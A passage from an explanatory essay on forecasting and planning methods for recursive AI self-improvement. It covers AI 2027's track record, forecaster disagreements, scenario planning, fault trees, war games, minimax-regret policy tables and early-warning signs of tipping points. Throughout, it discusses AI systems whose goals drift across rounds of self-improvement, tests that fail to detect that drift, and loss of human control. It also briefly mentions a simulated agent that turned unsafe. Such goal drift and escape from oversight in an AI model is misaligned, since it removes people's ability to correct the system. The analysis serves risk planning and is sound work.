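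Most of the story's descriptions of 2025 also held up, such as coding agents that were useful but unreliable. Some were easy to get right because they were already true when the story appeared. The story was clearly wrong about how close the competition would be. OpenBrain leads its rivals by three to nine months, whereas Lifland and Kokotajlo put the real lead among American companies at two months or less. This error matters more to the story than the one about valuations, because OpenBrain's committee can slow down without losing the lead only if no rival is close behind.

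If progress continued at 65% of the story's pace, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo move this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 to allow for slower growth in computing power and staff. But the calculation assumes 2025 was a typical year, which seems doubtful because METR later estimated that progress has roughly doubled in speed.

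The story has the leading company earning $55 billion a year by the end of 2026. Reuters reported in August, in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, that Anthropic had passed that level by the end of July. The timeline model also implies that by December AI systems will complete tasks of about 120 hours, or three working weeks, with 80% reliability. This may be impossible to check, because METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026). Muehlhauser describes a similar difficulty with a 1967 forecast of how many Americans would be aged 14 or over in 2000, since the two sources that could settle it disagreed substantially and one counted only people aged 15 or over.

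### How far apart forecasters are now

Recent forecasts still differ by decades. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of its experts in April and May 2026. Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from its users, had two relevant questions in July 2026, with about 1,800 and 1,900 participants. The figures for Kokotajlo and Lifland are from February.

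| Forecaster | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | Full automation of coding | 2029 |
| Lifland | Full automation of coding | Early 2030s |
| Metaculus | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Artificial general intelligence, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Artificial general intelligence, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |

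Part of the spread comes from differing definitions. An AI system could automate coding without being able to do most other work. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The later Metaculus date is for a system that must also, among other things, assemble a model car. A person could consistently believe that coding will be fully automated in 2029 and that the institute's definition will not be met until the 2040s.

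The institute's dates also leave out the possibility that AGI does not arrive this century. Its median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Someone who held that view, and whose median date was 2050 if AGI arrived this century, would give it only a 40% chance by 2050, so their overall median would be later.

Forecasts can differ because people define the same words differently. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* defines the term more precisely so that the prediction can be tested, and puts the chance at about 6%.

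Differing definitions do not fully explain the gap between these forecasts. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence about a year after the automation of coding, and Lifland about two years after. By their median forecasts, AI would far surpass people in nearly every field by the early to mid-2030s, well before the institute's median expert expects it to match the best professionals. The forecasters also disagree about how much automated research will speed up further research, and the growth models have not resolved this.

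### Whether accurate forecasters agree about the long run

The Persuasion Tournament was partly a test of whether the people who predicted recent events most accurately also shared a view of the distant future. Such a view would deserve extra weight. Forecasting Research Institute divided the participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, so the scores give no reason to trust the worried participants more or less than the unworried ones.

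Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI. The two groups had four months to discuss their reasons and incentives to share their best arguments, but neither changed the other's views much.

Forecasters can also score well because a disaster happened not to occur. In 1997 Tetlock's specialists in nuclear proliferation put the chance of nuclear war within ten years at 5%, and the other forecasters put it at 13%. There was no war, so the specialists scored better. If war had broken out in that decade, their average Brier score for the 10- and 25-year questions would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73. Tetlock and colleagues therefore recommend a logarithmic score for catastrophes, because it more heavily penalises forecasters who dismiss an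 event that then happens. A forecaster who gave such an event a 1% chance scores 0.98 under the Brier score, and one who gave it 10% scores 0.81. The penalties under the logarithmic score are 4.6 and 2.3.

The tournament's next group of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists, to which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and specialists 9%. Like the questions already scored, it concerns how soon AI reaches a certain level. The AI forecasts with known results were made one to five years ahead and mostly concerned test scores, revenue and the arrival of particular abilities. They give some evidence about when and how quickly AI will approach self-improvement. No scored forecast concerns the goals of AI systems, or who controls them, after several rounds of self-improvement. Even if every prediction in *AI 2027* came true up to the committee's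 decision, that would not favor either of its two endings.

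## Scenario analysis and planning under deep uncertainty

Governments and laboratories have to decide what to do about recursive self-improvement without knowing how it will turn out. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) defines deep uncertainty as not knowing, or not being able to agree on, the right model, the probabilities to put into it, or how to rank the outcomes. All three are disputed here, because people disagree about how to model growth, which probabilities to use, and whose values AI systems should serve, which affects how the outcomes are ranked.

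Risk analysts usually describe a risk by what could happen, how likely it is and how bad it would be. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) traces this scheme to a 1981 paper by Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick. Most scenario methods focus on what could happen, and some leave out how likely it is by design.

### Stories about several futures

Herman Kahn, a strategist at the American research organisation RAND, pioneered scenario analysis in the 1960s. In a common version, planners work as follows:

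1. They choose a decision and list the forces that could affect its results.
2. They pick two forces that are both important and very uncertain.
3. They combine the extremes of those two forces to get four futures, and write a consistent story about each.
4. They check how well each option would work in all four.

A scenario analysis of recursive self-improvement might build four futures from two uncertainties: whether capability grows slowly or fast, and whether later systems keep their starting goals. A rule that gives inspectors a year to examine each new system might work in both slow futures, but it would fail in both fast ones if a new system arrived every month.

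*Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, a post about the work of the research group Convergence Analysis, proposes this approach for existential risks from AI. Researchers would test strategies against accounts of how a catastrophe could happen and accounts of how humanity could avoid one. (The two endings of *AI 2027* are scenarios in this sense, although its dates are forecasts.)

The best-known success of scenario planning is Shell's. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) credits the method with helping the company do much better than its competitors in the 1973 oil crisis. The case made scenario planning popular in business, but it is weak evidence because it concerns one company in one crisis. Nobody knows how Shell would have done without its scenarios, or how many other companies wrote scenarios and gained nothing.

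There is also some evidence that scenarios can make judgement worse. In tests that Tetlock reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), experts tended to give each possible future a higher probability after imagining in detail how it could come about. Their probabilities for mutually exclusive futures then added up to well over 100%.

Vivid detail seems to make a scenario feel more likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break off. The second group gave higher probabilities, although a break in relations after an invasion can't be more likely than a break for any reason.

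A scenario about self-improvement can easily have ten steps. If each step has an 80% chance of following from the ones before, the whole scenario has only about an 11% chance of happening, however natural each step seems. Planners can limit how much they overestimate such scenarios by assigning probabilities to broad outcomes before reading any scenarios, and by making those probabilities add up to 100%. Or they can use scenarios only to look for weaknesses in a plan, which doesn't require probabilities.

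### Listing every combination

A set of four futures built from two forces leaves out all the others. General morphological analysis can include many more. Analysts list a problem's important dimensions and the possible conditions of each, form every combination, and remove those that contain a contradiction.

Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu (2024), in *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, used the method to imagine human technology 1,000 years from now, as a guide to what astronomers might find on other planets. They began with two types of economy, four types of political rule and two types of society, which give 16 combinations. They examined all 20 pairs of conditions and rejected eight, such as rule by one person in a society without hierarchy, which left three combinations. They also reduced 360 combinations of five aspects of technology to 11. Merging similar cases and joining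 the two sets gave ten scenarios.

Only one of the ten scenarios includes growth rapid enough to lead to interstellar expansion. The method gives no probabilities, so this doesn't mean expansion has a 10% chance. The result depends heavily on what the analysts consider consistent. Haqq-Misra and his co-authors kept moderately consistent pairs in their social list but only highly consistent ones in their technology list, and this filtering removed every scenario without organised global politics.

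*Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) applies the method to advanced AI. Its 14 dimensions include the speed of the transition, the kind of race between developers and the strength of international governance. Each dimension has three or four conditions, which makes 15,116,544 combinations. (The paper gives the total as 47 conditions, but the numbers multiplied add up to 46.) There are only 981 pairs of conditions from different dimensions, so people can review the pairs even though they could not read 15 million scenarios. Rejecting one pair, such as strong international governance together with an arms race, would remove a twelfth of all combinations, or about 1.26 million.

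Kilian and colleagues also asked AI researchers and risk specialists to rate each condition, and received 42 responses on impact and 79 on likelihood. Respondents gave a fast transition the highest impact rating, 88 out of 100, but a likelihood rating of only 45. The likelihood ratings are not probabilities, because those for advanced AI arriving in under 20 years, in 20 to 40 years and in over 40 years were 42, 66 and 43, which add up to 151.

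Kilian and colleagues scored each pair of conditions by averaging the two conditions' likelihood ratings. A fast transition (45) and power spread among several developers (66) get a combined likelihood of 55.5. But a fast transition might let one developer pull far ahead, which would make the combination much less likely than either condition alone. The respondents rated each condition independently, so the average can't reflect this. The method produces a checklist of futures that a planner might otherwise overlook, but neither team compared the judgement of people who had and hadn't used it.

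### Maps of causes with probabilities

A causal map links events with arrows from causes to effects. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) describes how organisations draw such maps and then search them for central events, clusters and feedback loops. A fault tree is a stricter version that starts from a catastrophe and works backwards to the combinations of events that could produce it. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) uses fault trees for catastrophes caused by AI systems that build successively more intelligent AI systems.

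The summary report *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) maps this debate, extending an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. The map covers routes to high-level machine intelligence, self-improvement, sudden jumps in capability, the effects of safety research, and ways people could lose control of AI. The project also built software that can attach probabilities to the map.

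Such a map can show where a disagreement comes from. Suppose people lose control if self-improvement is fast, the AI's goals drift and tests miss the drift. One person puts the chances of these events at 40%, 30% and 50%, each assuming the earlier ones happen, which makes the chance of losing control 6%. Another puts them at 50%, 3% and 40%, which makes it 0.6%. If the second person changed only the 3% to 30%, they would also get 6%. Their tenfold disagreement is therefore about goal drift, and arguing about the speed of self-improvement would not resolve it.

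Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can make an outcome look less likely than it is. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) concedes that a small result is nearly guaranteed once a forecaster accepts a long list of necessary steps. Lowering the probability of each of ten steps from 80% to 60% reduces the product from 11% to 0.6%. Forecasters can easily underestimate each step's probability if they forget to assume that the earlier steps have succeeded. They can also leave out other routes to the same result. With three independent routes, each with an 11% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 29%.

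Recursive self-improvement is especially hard to handle in these calculations because it is a loop. Unlike a causal map, a fault tree can't contain a loop, so an analyst has to draw each round of improvement separately and estimate its probabilities given the earlier rounds. Nobody has data for the later rounds. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that researchers still have few methods for assigning probabilities to AI scenarios or comparing their importance systematically. A map like MTAIR's is most clearly useful for locating disagreements, which it can do even if the final probability is wrong.

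### Playing through a race

Role-play can show how people would react to each other's decisions, which maps and lists don't. In the exercise Intelligence Rising, teams represent two governments and two technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and decides how to use its AI researchers, in secret if it wishes. A facilitator then works out what happens when all the teams act at once.

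Gruetzemacher and colleagues identify twelve recurring patterns in 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Companies usually raced each other and often stressed safety to governments while giving it less priority internally. Espionage and cyberattacks were widespread. Governments mostly acted only after problems had appeared, and hasty agreements often broke down. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI on the same final turn. Most players also overlooked how their early policies would shape later options.

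These patterns come partly from the game's design, which makes companies race ahead unless governments act early. Repeated races therefore don't provide independent evidence that real companies would race. The three facilitators who identified the patterns also helped design the game and wrote the article. They had completed reports for only 17 of the 43 games. In at least 25 games, more than half of the players worked in, or were training for, AI development or governance, which makes their actions more informed but less varied.

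There is better evidence for role play in general. In a 2005 study, Kesten Green gave students disguised descriptions of eight real conflicts and had some of the students act out the parties' roles. The role players' decisions matched the real ones about twice as often as predictions by game theorists or by students who only read the descriptions. But these conflicts had few parties and a short list of possible decisions, and all of them had already ended. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention a separate study, still forthcoming in 2024, of how Intelligence Rising affects its players.

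### Finding out where a policy fails

All of these methods describe possible futures, but planners must still choose what to do. Lempert and Popper recall that in the early 1990s Steve Bankes, a computer scientist at RAND, was asking how an imperfect model could help with such choices. His answer was exploratory modelling, in which an analyst runs the model under many different assumptions to see which consequences follow from which assumptions, rather than choosing the best inputs and treating the result as a prediction. Lempert (2015) stresses that no set of assumptions gets special status. Burtsev's table, which varied the gain from AI research over five values, is a very small example of exploratory modelling.

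Robust decision making uses these runs to improve a policy:

1. People propose a policy and agree on how to measure success.
2. A computer tests the policy in hundreds to millions of possible futures.
3. The analysts look for the conditions that the failures have in common. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) calls this step scenario discovery.
4. People revise the policy to deal with those conditions, and the computer tests it again.

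Planning under deep uncertainty looks for a policy that does reasonably well in most futures, even if another policy would be better in the most likely one. Lempert and colleagues demonstrated the method on economic growth and the environment over the twenty-first century. They rejected several policies before settling on one that sets ten-year environmental targets and adjusts every year to meet them, unless the cost is too high. It did well over a wide range of futures and under four ways of valuing the results. They then asked colleagues to invent surprises, added these to the model, and tested the policy again. They also described the few futures in which it still failed, so that decision makers would know the risks of choosing it.

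The US Bureau of Reclamation has since used the method in a study of the Colorado River. Researchers can easily show that the method finds weaknesses in a policy, but showing that its users make better decisions is much harder, because the policies have to run for decades and nobody sees how the alternatives would have turned out.

### A small example with three policies

The table applies the method to three invented policies for recursive self-improvement. Each number is a score for how good a policy's result would be in one of three futures.

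| Policy | Slow growth | Fast growth, goals correct themselves | Fast growth, goals drift | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks between rounds | 10 | 10 | −20 | 25 |
| A fixed long pause after every round | 5 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| A pause only when a test measures drift | 9 | 8 | 3 | 2 |

A policy's regret in a given future is the gap between its score and the best score any of the policies achieves there. If goals drift, the best score is 5, so having no checks has a regret of 25. The fixed pause has its largest regret, 6, when growth is fast and goals correct themselves. Pausing only when a test measures drift never has a regret above 2, so it is the best choice under minimax regret, the rule of picking the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

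Max-min, a more cautious rule, compares only the worst score of each option. It favors the fixed pause, whose worst score is 4, over the measured pause, whose worst score is 3. This choice raises the worst score by 1 point but gives up 4 points in each of the other two futures. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) notes that max-min decisions are often too conservative.

People who use probabilities could reach the same decision even if their probabilities differ. With these scores, the measured pause has the highest average score for anyone who puts the chance of fast growth with drifting goals between 8% and 67%. Two people who put it at 10% and 60% should therefore both choose the pause, even though they disagree greatly about the long-run outcome.

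All of this assumes that the test works. If it fails to detect drift, the measured pause does as badly as having no checks. Its last score falls to −20 and its largest regret rises to 25, which makes the fixed pause, with a largest regret of 6, the best of the three. The measured pause remains the best if the test catches drift at least 83% of the time (using the measured pause's average score in the future where goals drift). Existing drift measures are far from showing that they can do this, since they mostly track changes in a system's answers.

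Planners then revise the policy. Suppose developers pause whenever the test detects drift, and also pause briefly for a full inspection after every third round. This policy might score 8, 7 and 4 if the test works, and 1 if goals drift and the test misses it. Its largest regret would be 4, which is lower than the fixed pause's even when planners allow for a faulty test.

Real applications use many more cases. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) builds 100 versions of a climate and economic model, finds the best policy for each, and compares the 100 policies by their largest regret across all versions. Nothing similar exists for self-improving AI, and the scores would be much harder to justify. Climate researchers can roughly calculate the damage from a given amount of warming, but the −20 in the table is only an assumption about how bad drifting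 goals would be.

### Simulated agents and warnings of a tipping point

A planner who wants to pause before goals drift too far needs to know in advance what that drift would look like. Researchers who study complex systems have two tools that might help.

In an agent-based model, a computer simulates many individuals who follow simple rules and react to each other. Suppose ten laboratories each drop their safety checks once enough others have done so. The first drops them whatever the others do, the second once one other has, the third once two have, and so on up to nine. The first laboratory sets off the second, which sets off the third, until all ten have dropped their checks. But if the second laboratory waits for two others instead of one, the process stops after the first. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described this effect in 1978, using the example of a crowd on the verge of a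 riot.

The average laboratory is almost the same in both cases, so data on averages would not distinguish them. A modeller who gets one laboratory slightly wrong could predict a false collapse or miss a real one. Checking that the model matches past events does little to prevent this, because many different sets of rules can reproduce the same history.

In 2020, The Anh Han and colleagues simulated an AI race in which developers could take safety precautions or skip them to go faster, and copied whoever did best. When a developer could win the race quickly, those who ignored safety did better. In longer races, society would have gained from more risk-taking under some conditions. The results help show which facts a regulator would need to find out, such as how long the race will last, but they don't predict what real laboratories will do.

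The other tool tests for signs that a system is close to a tipping point, where it leaves one basin of attraction for another. Some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach such a point. If a fraction *a* of any deviation remains after each round, and each round adds a new random disturbance with a variance of 1, the deviations have a long-run variance of 1/(1 − a²).

| Fraction of a deviation left after one round | Rounds until half of it is gone | Variance of the deviations |
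|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50 |

Researchers could repeatedly give an AI system a harmless new habit and count how many rounds it takes to disappear. If the habit took longer to disappear each time, the system's tendency to return to its earlier behavior might be weakening. This approach has worked in simple biological systems. In 2012, Lei Dai and colleagues found that yeast populations became more variable and recovered more slowly as they approached collapse.

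Looking for early warning signs also fails when a large random shock pushes a system out of a stable state that was not weakening, because there is nothing to detect beforehand. Peter Ditlevsen and Sigfus Johnsen argued in 2010 that this explains why they found no warning before the abrupt warmings of the last ice age. The simulated customer-service agent that turned unsafe, apparently because of one well-rated refund, may be a similar case.

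The method can also produce false alarms. Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings simulated a population that was not approaching a tipping point and picked out the runs that had collapsed by chance. These runs often showed the supposed warning signs. Researchers who test the method only on past collapses can therefore overestimate how well it works.

Even a fairly good signal produces mostly false alarms if tipping points are rare. Suppose one in twenty periods leads up to a tipping point, and a signal goes off in 80% of these periods and 20% of the others. Only about 17% of its alarms would be real. That rate might still be acceptable if each alarm led to a short pause.

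Too little data may be the larger problem for recursive self-improvement. If the true fraction of a deviation that remains after each round is 0.5, an estimate of it from 20 rounds has a typical error of about 0.19, so the estimate could easily be 0.3 or 0.7. By the time researchers had observed enough rounds to notice a slowdown, the systems and their training methods would probably have changed, and the earlier measurements might no longer apply.

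### Futures that no scenario includes

A set of scenarios can leave out the future that happens. Lempert and colleagues think any small number of stories about the long run is bound to be wrong, so they recommend using hundreds to millions of scenarios. But running the same model a million times only varies what the model already contains, so no run of a growth model will produce goal drift.

Larger lists also have gaps. None of the 14 dimensions used by Kilian and colleagues concerns whether goals stay the same from one AI system to the next. Haqq-Misra and colleagues excluded human extinction because they wanted to study societies that still function. The game Intelligence Rising explores in great detail how the world might reach the most advanced AI, but a dice roll usually helps decide whether that AI is safe, and the game then ends.

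Analysts who use robust decision making partly answer this objection by asking outsiders to suggest possible surprises and by preferring policies that can be adjusted later. Policymakers then don't have to anticipate every future, but adjustment works only if they notice unexpected developments and respond while they still have the time and power to change course. If each round of self-improvement took a month and governments needed a year to agree on a response, twelve rounds would pass before they acted, and a lock-in during any of them would make the response useless.
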